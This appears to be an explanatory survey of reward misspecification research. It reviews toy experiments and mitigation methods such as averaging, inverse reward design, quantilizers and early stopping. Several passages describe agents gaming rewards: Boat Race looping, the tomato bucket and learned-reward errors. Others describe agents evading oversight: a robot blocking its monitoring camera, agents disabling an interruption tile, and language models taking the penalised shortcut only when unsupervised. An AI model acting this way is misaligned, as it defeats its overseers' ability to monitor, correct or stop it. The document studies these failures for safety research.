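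$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa \approx 8\delta^2$$

where the approximation for κ holds when δ is small. The derivation needs two corrections. Gaikwad's own rule for the answers makes them equally likely under both reward functions, so no amount of data could separate the two. The bound above instead assumes that answers favor the truly better option in both cases. Also, n has to count every example drawn, not only those that people label.

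With α = 0.001 and answers that are right 55% of the time, the exponent reaches −1 after about 50,000 examples. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/(αδ²), so a rare and poorly labeled region takes many examples to learn but can still be learned. If answers there are right only half the time, δ is zero and more data doesn't help.

Gaikwad's loss is an average over the same distribution that supplies the examples, so errors in a rare region add little to it. An optimizer can still steer every outcome into that region, as the learner that chooses 10 does, and the errors there then affect every outcome. A preference for simple functions doesn't prevent this. A straight line is simpler than a straight line with a drop, so a learner with that preference will assume there is no drop and choose 10.

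## What have experiments in small simulated worlds found?

In a small simulated world, training can produce both the proxy and its error, which were chosen by hand in the worked examples so far, with a program standing in for the human. Most of these experiments date from 2015 to 2023 and used agents far weaker than current ones, but in 2026 researchers reused some of the worlds with language models.

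### Too many apples

A threshold on a count is one of the easiest sharp boundaries to simulate. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, built a grid world where an agent presses a button to collect apples. A simulated human tolerates this up to a point, then gets angry and starts taking the apples, which lowers the agent's reward. A second button switches on an electric fence that scares the human off, but the fence reduces the agent's reward at every step. The best strategy is to switch it on just before the human gets angry, so the agent needs a rough estimate of the threshold.

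Nobody told the agent what the human wanted. To test whether its neural network had learned this anyway, Wichers trained a small classifier on only 50 labeled examples to predict from the network's activations (the numbers its neurons output) whether the human was content. Wichers scored the classifier by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

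| What the classifier read | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 |
| The single most informative activation | 0.88 |
| The image of the grid | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| A compressed version of the image | 0.60 |

The agent in the fourth row had trained in the same world, but its reward gave it no incentive to track the human's mood, and its activations were no more useful than the raw image. The advantage in the first row therefore seems to come from the penalty. This also limits the method, because an agent has an incentive to learn where a boundary is if crossing it lowers its own reward, but not if crossing it harms only people.

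The classifier's AUC of 0.93 means it still ranks 7% of pairs in the wrong order, and ranking accuracy poorly predicts what happens when an optimizer maximizes a proxy. Wichers proposed using the classifier as a new reward function but left that experiment for later.

In 2021, the same researcher and three collaborators reported a broader test. In their slightly different description of the grid, the human switches on the fence if the agent takes too many apples, and this costs the agent reward. They again used 50 training examples and tried several ways of reusing the agent's network. Adding new layers to the network and training them on the labels worked better than a classifier trained on images, but did not significantly improve on the 2020 result.

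The team also tried VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire. A monster represented the simulated human and attacked either the agent or an infected marine, and the classifier had to identify the target. With little labeled data, a classifier using the agent's network did no better than one using images, and the team did not take the experiment further. They had prepared a version in StarCraft II, but training an agent in it took a lot of compute and was unstable.

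A commenter suggested that such results might depend on the choice of world. The apple threshold might be so easy to learn from images that the agent's network can't add much, while a preference about how sublime a haiku is would be too hard for the agent as well. The method could help only between these extremes of difficulty, and the commenter asked why the team thought their worlds were in that range. A team member replied that they had mostly gone by intuition and adjusted as results came in. One success and one failure in worlds chosen this way are not enough to estimate how often the method would work elsewhere.

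### A camera the robot can block

Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a robot that evades its supervision. The robot pushes blocks around a small grid, and its designers want one block in a hole. The robot gets 1 point if a block is in the hole when the task ends, and loses a tiny amount for every step. A second program monitors the bottom row through a camera and switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole.

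The flaw is in the reward, which is noisy. Each block in the hole has only a 99% chance of earning the robot its point, so with k blocks the chance is

$$1 - 0.01^k$$

One block gives 0.99, two give 0.9999, and all six give 0.999999999999. The robot can therefore gain slightly by pushing a block in front of the camera, putting the others in the hole, and pushing the last one in where the camera can see it.

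Readers soon programmed this thought experiment. *AI Risk Demos*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, reports that a DQN agent, which learns by trial and error without planning ahead, gradually learned the bad strategy after perhaps 100,000 trials. The programmers had lowered the chance of a reward from 99% to 80% because the original value made learning much slower.

*Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* describes a smaller version that Armstrong later programmed, in which the robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead. At a planning depth of 3, the robot crashes itself to avoid the penalty for further steps. At 6, it pushes one box into the hole and the camera program switches it off, as intended. At 17, it blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes, and at 20 it pushes in all of them. The reward function is the same at every depth, so someone who tested the robot only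 at a depth of 6 would have seen nothing wrong.

*AI Risk Demos* argues that a planning agent could also find the bad strategy without having tried it, so watching its earlier behavior would give no warning. It suggests that a better model of the world, or ten times as much search (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), could make a well-behaved agent behave badly.

Commenters on the 2015 post asked why anyone would write such a reward function when it would have been just as easy to write the correct one, which gives a point for the first block and a penalty for any more. Another commenter replied that an example simple enough to make the problem obvious is also easy to dismiss. Someone else expected that if the robot learned by trial and error, the designers would notice what it was doing long before it got all six blocks into the hole.

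### Penalties the agent can't see

In the box-pushing world described earlier, the agent never sees the penalty for getting the box stuck. Leike and colleagues built four other worlds in which the visible reward differs from the hidden score. In Boat Race, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, but the hidden score measures progress around the track. The boat can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one tile. In another world, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket over its head makes them all look watered.

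In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The agent's reward includes this penalty only if a supervisor is present, which has a 50% chance, but the hidden score always includes it.

In the off-switch world, a tile on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a longer path over a button that disables the tile. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the detour raises the average visible reward but lowers the hidden score.

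Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In the off-switch world, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. In the other four worlds with hidden scores, both algorithms learned to earn a high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. They took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, moved back and forth on the track, ignored whether the box got stuck and used the bucket. The researchers had expected these failures, since neither algorithm has a way of handling a reward function that leaves something out.

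Another test is closer to the running example because it moves an edge. An agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then faces a lake where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The visible reward is correct here. After training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the changed world and A2C averaged −78.5, although reaching the goal was worth 50 points. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

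Leike and colleagues defend the fairness of judging an agent by a score it can't see. They argue that real reward functions will often be incomplete, and they want agents that follow the spirit of an instruction. They also think hidden penalties deserve priority over problems like the moved bridge. An agent has an incentive to get better at crossing lava because doing so earns more reward, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

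### The same grids with language models

In 2026, two groups of experiments put language models in these worlds. The scores for Absent Supervisor are easiest to interpret next to what simple strategies would earn. According to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the long route is worth 41 points. The shortcut is worth 17 with the penalty and 47 without it. With the supervisor present half the time, the averages are:

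| Strategy | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always the shortcut | 32 | 17 |

Çağatan and Zhao gave models the grid as text, with no description of the goal, the rewards or the dangers. Without training in this world, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13, which is close to the last row. They then trained small Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both measures, with no such gap. Afterward, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25.

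The paper describes the gap as narrower for the larger model, but it is 15 points for both models in these figures. A 30-point penalty produces a 15-point gap if the agent steps on the tile in every unsupervised episode. An agent that always took the shortcut couldn't average 40 visible points. If the routes score the same in both versions of the world, the larger model had probably learned to avoid the tile mainly when the supervisor was there. The figures are approximate, and the 14-billion-parameter run stopped before training fully converged.

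In Boat Race, training produced the same back-and-forth loop as in 2017. The two larger models ended with about 22 visible points and a hidden score near 0, whereas completing laps earns about 50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models find the nearest reward at once, so they never try the lap that would earn more. Prompts to explore, a longer memory of past steps, more precise credit for individual moves and added randomness all failed to fix the problem.

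Some of the failures may have occurred because the models weren't told the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told a large Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. But another version of that model, which reasons at length before acting, scored 48 without that instruction.

A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In the off-switch world, the reasoning model had a hidden score of 41, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up.

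Gallego supplied some of the missing information by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a one-bit warning whenever an action was dangerous. After every three episodes, the models wrote rules for themselves. After three rounds, both had a median hidden score of 43 in the box-pushing world, compared with 35 for versions that reflected only on the visible reward. In Absent Supervisor, Gemini reached 41. The paper's text gives the same score for Claude, but its results table gives a median of 25, with runs from 17 to 41.

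The paper also concludes that reflecting on reward alone encourages reward hacking. In Boat Race, Claude's median hidden score fell from 20 with a fixed prompt to −10 after reflection on reward alone. But the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so Claude was getting worse at the task rather than exploiting the proxy.

The warnings came from the hidden score, so the experimenter still had to know where the dangers were. Gallego argues that a reviewer can often recognize a dangerous action without being able to write the rule it breaks. When half of the safe steps came with false warnings, Claude's hidden score fell by 15% on average across five worlds, but in Absent Supervisor it fell from 41 to 17. The experiments did not test a monitor that misses real dangers.

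### A wrong rule that works anyway

A researcher can also examine the learned reward function instead of the agent. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* found a learned reward close to 1 in a grid with no goal and explains why. The true reward is 1 if the agent has just moved onto a goal square. The network had apparently learned to output 0 if any goal was visible and 1 otherwise. In training there was only one goal, and the agent hid it by standing on it, so both rules gave the same reward on every example.

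The researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the network's output. Applying the true rule requires the picture from before the move, which shows where the goal was, but the network responded almost entirely to the picture from after it. This suggested that the network had not learned the true rule, and hand-made test cases confirmed it. With two goals on the grid, the learned function gave about 0 for reaching one of them, where the true reward was 1.

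This error turned out to be harmless. An agent trained on the learned function in the two-goal world did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. The function gave slightly negative values everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The paper explains that the error would be disastrous if the world also contained an object that removed every goal when the agent touched it. The learned function would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would never earn a true reward again.

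In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward function relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the function relied on the ball instead. The researchers hid the Seaquest score display and trained an agent on the resulting noisy rewards. It earned 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the two agents earned 712 and 1,746 points, respectively. The agent trained on the learned reward did better relative to the other agent when the display was hidden, so a large change in the function's output was a poor predictor of how much worse the agent would do.

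### Training a new agent from scratch

Researchers who learn reward functions from comparisons usually train an agent at the same time and judge the method by how well that agent does. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the learned function and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the function captured the task, the new agent should do about as well as the first.

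One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward. The researchers used 2,000 comparisons each time, all answered by a program, and varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. When the first agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse. A likely reason is that a well-trained agent produces mostly clips of good running, so the learned reward function gets little information about the clumsy movement every new agent starts with.

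The second test, a 20-by-20 grid, shows the errors more directly. A wall with a narrow gap divides an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The first agent mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons involved the outside room. The learned function wrongly gave some outside squares high rewards. Some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and ended with a true reward near zero.

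Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks removed these failures, and every new agent did at least as well as the first. Averaging hardly changed the first agent's performance, so the usual test would not have shown the benefit.

A rough calculation shows how much averaging can help. Suppose the outside room has 200 squares, a network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, and an error of more than two standard deviations attracts an agent. A single network then has about a 99% chance of making at least one such error. Averaging five independent networks shrinks the spread of the errors by a factor of √5, which lowers that chance to below 0.1%. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

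In a simpler 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, training the first agent for longer did not harm the new agents, even when the learned rewards differed more from the true ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world an agent either finds the best behavior or fails completely. They caution that ensembles and shorter training may not help with larger tasks.

### What the choice of world decided in advance

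In these experiments, good performance in training could hide a serious error. The errors appeared when someone changed the conditions by moving a bridge, removing a goal or training a new agent. They then did harm in some experiments but not in others, and the experimenter's choice of world often determined whether they did.

The behavior of Armstrong's robot depends on the penalty for each step, which the original post describes only as tiny. A second block raises the chance of a reward by 0.0099. If the penalty is 0.001 and hiding a second block from the camera takes 15 extra steps, the added penalties outweigh the gain and the robot does better to stop at one block. The sixth block adds only about one in ten billion, so pushing in all six is worthwhile only if the penalty is almost zero. A commenter on *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* recalled trying to get an earlier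 demo to behave deceptively and finding that the best move under its rules was exactly what the humans wanted.

In Absent Supervisor, the unsupervised shortcut earns 6 more visible points than the long route, so an agent that maximizes visible reward will take the shortcut however large the hidden penalty is. If the designers had put the penalty tile on the long route instead, the same algorithm would have had a perfect hidden score without being any safer.

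The HalfCheetah result is stronger evidence because nobody designed the world to produce the failure. The true reward depends only on the robot's speed and effort and has no sharp boundary. The program also answered the comparisons using the same formula the learner assumed. A standard training method still produced reward functions that worked for one agent and failed for the next.

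## Which methods keep an optimizer out of the penalty region?

None of the agents in those small worlds allowed for errors in its reward function. Researchers have tried to build in that allowance by changing the optimizer's beliefs, how strongly it optimizes, the reward itself and the training data. In the running example, where the true reward is x up to 7 and x − 20 beyond, several of these methods settle near x = 6, just short of the penalty region. They fail when people are wrong about something the method required them to know in advance.

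### Averaging over possible edges

Suppose a learner knows that the reward rises with x and drops by P somewhere, and thinks the edge is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10. For x in this range, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x)] = x - P\,\frac{x-6}{4}$$

Moving one unit to the right earns 1 point and adds 25 percentage points to the chance of having crossed the edge. An optimizer that maximizes expected reward therefore stays at 6 if P is above 4 and goes to 10 if P is below 4. With the true penalty of 20, it stays at 6 and gives up only 1 point. It doesn't need a precise estimate of P, so comparisons showing only that the penalty exceeds 13 would be enough.

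Averaging works less well if the learner doubts whether there is a penalty at all. If it gives a 10% chance to a penalty of 20 and a 90% chance to none, the average penalty is 2 and the optimizer goes to 10. This happens because, as an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* explains, maximizing expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as maximizing their mean, so the amount of disagreement among them has no effect.

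Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends averaging with the example of a robot that can move left or right. One candidate reward function gives 1 point for each turn the robot spends in the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left one being correct and can't learn any more, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

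People who want the robot in the right square would still agree to this policy if they didn't yet know which function it would find more probable, because moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle. The result still looks like a typical Goodhart failure, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points in probability makes the right square irrelevant. Armstrong concludes that people who fear such outcomes must know something about their values that the robot doesn't. He gives four conditions under which an averaging robot should be reasonably safe.

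The optimizer must maximize the average of the candidate reward functions instead of the most probable one. If there is a 40% chance of a cliff at 7, the most probable function has no cliff, and an optimizer that maximizes it goes to 10, where the expected reward is 2. The expected reward is highest at 7.

The ideal reward function must also be among the candidates, and the learner must not give it too low a probability. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to ensure, because people's real values are probably more complex than the proxies and learners tend to favor simple functions. In the running example, the learner must give the cliff a probability of at least 15% to keep the optimizer at 7. If the odds start even and each extra bit of description halves them, a cliff that takes three extra bits to describe gets a probability of 11%.

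The third condition is normalization, or putting all the candidates on a common scale. Otherwise the robot concentrates on whichever function offers high rewards most easily. Armstrong concedes that every standard method introduces small distortions, but with a cliff the distortion can be large. If each candidate is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the optimizer stays at 7 only when the cliff's probability is at least 26% for a penalty of 20, or 23% for a penalty of 200. Without rescaling, these thresholds are 15% and 1.5%, so rescaling removes most of the effect of the penalty's size.

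Finally, if people's values have diminishing returns, the candidates must have them too. When each further turn spent in a square earns slightly less than the last, the left–right robot keeps returning to both squares forever, however lopsided the probabilities are. Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart failures partly because they know that twice as much friendship doesn't make up for having no fun.

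A compromise option also helps when one exists. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 under the left function and 0.5 under the right one. Its expected reward is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses the new square and scores fairly well under both functions.

These conditions don't help if the learner has ruled out the true reward function. If it is wrongly certain that the edge is between 8 and 10, the optimizer goes to 8 and earns −12. In a comment on the post, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the argument assumes the robot can't learn more about its reward. If it can, optimizing either the most probable function or the average is almost always worse than learning first.

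### Treating the proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* offers a way to decide which candidates to take seriously. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account where the designer tested it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behavior in the training world:

$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{average true reward of the proxy's behavior in training}\big)$$

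A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the proxy. Alice tested her proxy only in places without lava, so it leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples possible true rewards and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the samples.

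Suppose the designer in the running example wrote "reward x" after testing only outcomes from 0 to 6. Every reward function with a cliff past 6 would have led to the same choice in those tests, x = 6. If the sampled reward functions include some with large penalties starting just past 6, the robot stays at 6 and earns 6 points, even if it assigns a cliff a low probability. An optimizer that averaged over the samples might go to 10.

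"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in grid worlds where 5% of the test map was lava and the training map had none. Robots that took the proxy reward literally often drove through the lava, while robots using the method mostly avoided it. In another test, one sensor read lava as grass and a second read it as the target. The robot using the method went to a target that both sensors recognized.

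In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each cell and no lava detector. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to the measurements. It did worse when a program first labeled each cell as grass, dirt or target and the proxy scored those labels. The robot then had to learn about rewards for the raw measurements from behavior planned using the labels, which made it harder to work out what it should be uncertain about.

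Planning for the worst case also requires a zero point. If staying put counts as 0 under every candidate reward function, the robot moves only when some action is better than staying put under all of them. In a preliminary comparison, setting the zero point at the average behavior in training gave the best results.

According to the paper, this caution also keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward to be close to one of the candidates, which in these experiments were all weighted sums of measured features. If the only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would represent the true reward well.

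Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, applies the same idea to patches, the penalties designers add after they notice a problem. A robot loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches a flag. Its designers notice that its shortest route crosses a baby, so they add a penalty of 100 for crossing the baby. The robot then takes a route over some vases, which they also valued. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From other examples, it might estimate that people value one in six unknown objects and that crossing a valued one loses 10 points. A nine-turn route over two unknown objects then has an expected reward of −12.3, which the robot can compare with longer, safer routes.

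People may underestimate how many things they value. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then revise this to one in nine and then one in six. In hindsight, the answer is one in three. A robot that noticed this pattern could go straight to one in three. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how this would work if the designers had been certain that something was worthless and had given the robot no reason to doubt it. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped.

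### Choosing at random from the best options

Another approach keeps the flawed proxy but optimizes it less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take with their usual probabilities. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimizer restricted to actions in that distribution.

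Taylor's main result limits the harm. Let c be an action's cost, the amount by which the proxy overstates its true reward, and suppose this is never negative. Choosing from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as probable as before, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of actions incurs, on average, at most 10 times the penalty of the base distribution. Choosing from the top hundredth raises that limit to 100 times.

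In the running example, let the proxy be x. If the base is uniform from 0 to 10, its average cost is 6, because the proxy overstates the true reward by 20 points in three outcomes out of ten. The top half, from 5 to 10, has an average cost of 12, exactly the limit, and an average true reward of −4.5, compared with −1 for imitating the base. If the base is instead uniform over the tested range from 0 to 6, the top tenth runs from 5.4 to 6 and has an average true reward of 5.7 and no cost.

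Some optimization is possible when the base distribution only rarely crosses the edge. If the base is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, choosing from the top hundredth of outcomes earns 5.6, and choosing from the top thousandth earns 5.7. Choosing from the top ten-thousandth earns only 0.6, because almost a third of those outcomes are past the edge. Choosing q well therefore requires knowing roughly how often the base distribution crosses the edge.

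MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this as the main contribution. If people can easily specify a safe policy but know nothing about the costs except that they are never negative, they might as well use something like a quantilizer.

A quantilizer's limit on the probability of disaster becomes much weaker when choices repeat. If it picks from the top tenth of its base distribution at each of ten independent steps, a disastrous sequence can be up to ten billion times as probable as it would be under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

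*When to use quantilization* explains why human demonstrations are a natural base. A teacher may forget to mention some failures in the reward function, but shouldn't often commit them when demonstrating the task. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested this idea in three games with flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forward but earned points for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, which an agent could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

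The quantilizers earned more true reward than ordinary optimizers in all three games, but plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Quantilizing clearly succeeded only in Hopper, where imitating the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations did much better than imitating all of them. Taylor's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the proxy could overrate the agent's behavior but never underrate it. Carey also proves that when the proxy can only underrate behavior, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

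### Stopping early

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that stopping optimization at the right moment can prevent a fall in the true reward. They describe an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later actions for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviors form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and an agent's reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

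Optimization moves the agent along the proxy's arrow. If this arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, both rewards rise at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face. The proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the proxy's arrow points straight up and the true reward's points 45 degrees to the right of it. The agent moves up until it meets a wall that slopes up to the left. If the wall is at 60 degrees to the horizontal, each unit of movement along it raises the proxy reward by 0.87 and the true reward by 0.26. If the wall is at 30 degrees, each unit raises the proxy reward by 0.5 but lowers the true reward by 0.26.

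People don't know the true reward's direction, but they may know that it is within some angle θ of the proxy's. Under the rule, the agent stops when the proxy reward's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its initial rate. If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 71% of the initial rate. The agent would continue along the steep wall, where the gain is 87% of the initial rate, and stop at the shallow one, where it is 50%.

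Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in grids, cliff walks, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random reward function. With ordinary optimization, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, a figure that depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. The losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

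The rule also works in the running example if it uses the correct angle. Suppose the proxy puts the edge at 7.01, and the optimizer starts with equal probabilities for the 1,001 rounded outcomes. The two reward functions are then about 5 degrees apart. The optimizer follows the steepest path and stops when its choices range from about 3.4 to 7.01, where it earns 5.7 on average. The best stopping point on that path would earn 6.3, and continuing to the end would earn −12.99.

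But the angle is hard to estimate when the error is small and rare. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from direct judgments of the true reward. In this example, 100 random judgments would miss the only wrong outcome 90% of the time. The estimated angle would then be zero, and the optimizer would continue to the end. For the straight-line proxy x, the angle is about 128 degrees, so no amount of optimization is safe. If someone assumed it was 5 degrees, the optimizer would stop with its choices between 8 and 10 and earn −10.7 on average.

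### Loss aversion and hard constraints

Researchers can also change the reward so that losses count for more than gains. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, do this for agents with several objectives. They transform the reward for each objective separately and then add the results. One of their transformations is

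$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1), & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x}, & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A gain of 10 counts as 2.4, while a loss of 10 counts as about −22,000.

If the optimizer has a single objective and can choose any outcome with certainty, the transformation doesn't change its choice, because it preserves the order of outcomes. An optimizer with the proxy x still picks 10. The transformation can change the choice when the penalty is a separate objective and outcomes are uncertain. Suppose again that aiming for 7 overshoots the edge 5% of the time, while aiming for 5 is safe. With a penalty of 20, aiming for 7 scores about 7 on progress and an average of −1 on the penalty. These transform to 2.08 and −1.72, which sum to 0.36. Aiming for 5 gives 1.79, so the agent chooses 5. That choice gives up 1 point on average if the penalty is 20, but it would be right if the penalty were 200.

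Smith and colleagues tested their transformations in four small worlds. In one, an agent delivers bottles that break if dropped, and it sometimes drops one when carrying two. An agent trained with the transformation above learned this task faster than one trained with an earlier method, which improves performance only after safety reaches a fixed threshold. The researchers prefer gradual tradeoffs partly because designers may not know where to put a threshold.

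A gradual tradeoff works poorly at a sharp boundary, though. Another transformation squares the size of each violation. If people want x to stay at or below 7, the optimizer maximizes x − (x − 7)² past the edge. The maximum is at x = 7.5, where the true reward is −12.5. Multiplying the squared term by 100 moves the maximum only to 7.005, which is still in the penalty region. The squared penalty is almost flat close to the edge, so a small enough step across always increases the optimizer's objective.

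A fixed penalty that applies as soon as x passes 7 avoids this problem, but the optimizer will still cross if the gain is large enough. If outcomes ran to 30 instead of 10, a reward of x − 20 past the edge would reach 10 at x = 30, more than the 7 available before the edge. A designer who never wants the system to cross needs a *hard constraint*, which excludes outcomes past the edge whatever their reward. But if every action has some chance of crossing, a strict constraint rules out every action. The designer then has to choose an acceptable probability of crossing, which again means deciding how much risk is worth taking.

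Chen, Shah and Bobu, in *Interpretable Human-in-the-Loop In-Context Preference Learning Via Preference Boundaries*, propose learning preference boundaries from people's corrections. Each boundary consists of an attribute, a threshold and the allowed side of that threshold. For example, a passenger might limit aggressive driving, measured by speed and jerkiness, and set a higher limit for the city than for the suburbs. The researchers plan to combine these boundaries with a program that checks a robot's movements.

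In small preliminary tests with the language model GPT-4o, boundaries helped the model follow unstated preferences. After a single correction, it arranged books by color with 75% accuracy, compared with 20% without boundaries. It could also write a function that scored a correct placement better than a wrong one, but not one that gave negative numbers to allowed placements and positive numbers to forbidden ones. The model had learned to rank placements but not to locate the limit between allowed and forbidden ones, which a hard constraint requires.

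### Better data near the edge

A few bad examples can help a learner a lot if it can represent a drop in reward. Suppose a learner is given the true reward at each whole number from 0 to 6 and assigns every other outcome the reward of its nearest example. All outcomes from 5.5 to 10 then tie for the highest proxy reward, and picking one of them at random earns −5.6 on average. Adding one bad example at x = 9 narrows the tie to outcomes from 5.5 to 7.5 and raises the average to 1.5. Adding it at x = 8 instead narrows the tie to outcomes from 5.5 to 7 and raises the average to 6.25. The example closer to the edge is more useful because it rules out more of the penalty region.

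An agent can also ask for the examples it needs. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, Armstrong (2020) imagines an agent that learned to reach a red door and now finds only a blue door and a red window. It should be willing to give up something to ask which one its designers want.

In the running example, suppose again that the edge is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10 and the penalty is 20. Without asking where the edge is, the agent stays at 6. If it asks whether 8 is good, it can move to 8 after a yes and stay at 6 after a no, so its expected reward is 7. The first question therefore adds 1 point to the expected reward, the second adds half a point and the third a quarter. If each question reduces the reward by 0.3 points, the agent should ask two and then act. Asking works only if someone can recognize a bad outcome when asked about it, preferably before the agent produces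 it.

For physical robots, producing bad examples is a large part of the cost. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models for robots need many more examples of bad behavior, because existing robot data consist mostly of successes. They compared three such models with people's judgments of real robot videos. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs as people did on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52–62% on tasks with tools (guessing would give 50%). In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, yet all three models kept raising its reward.

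Tian and colleagues then gave one model examples of failures in its instructions, without retraining it. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, the model also needed reward scores for each moment of the failed attempts, which raised its accuracy by about 10%. These figures measure how well the model ranks behavior, not how a robot would behave if it maximized the model's rewards.

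They consider the objection that robots can't safely produce enough failures, and that reward models should estimate their own uncertainty instead. They reply that a model trained only on successes has little basis for estimating how often it will mistake a failure for a success. They mainly want laboratories to stop discarding the failures that already occur, especially those that look like progress, which in the running example are outcomes just past the edge.

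### What each method must know, and what caution costs

The table gives the true reward each method earns in the running example when its assumption is right and when it is wrong.

| Method | What people must supply | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over possible edges | A range that contains the edge | 6 (range 6–10) | −12 (range 8–10) |
| Plan for the worst candidate | Candidates that include a cliff | 6 | −10 (no cliff included) |
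| Choose from the top tenth | A base that rarely crosses the edge | 5.7 (base 0–6) | −10.5 (base 0–10) |
| Stop early, with the proxy's edge at 7.01 | The angle between proxy and true reward | 5.7 (5 degrees) | −12.99 (0 degrees) |
| Hard constraint | The position of the edge | 7 | −12.99 (edge at 7.01) |
| Ask, halving the range 6–10 | A judge who recognizes bad outcomes | 7 | −12 (judge approves of 8) |

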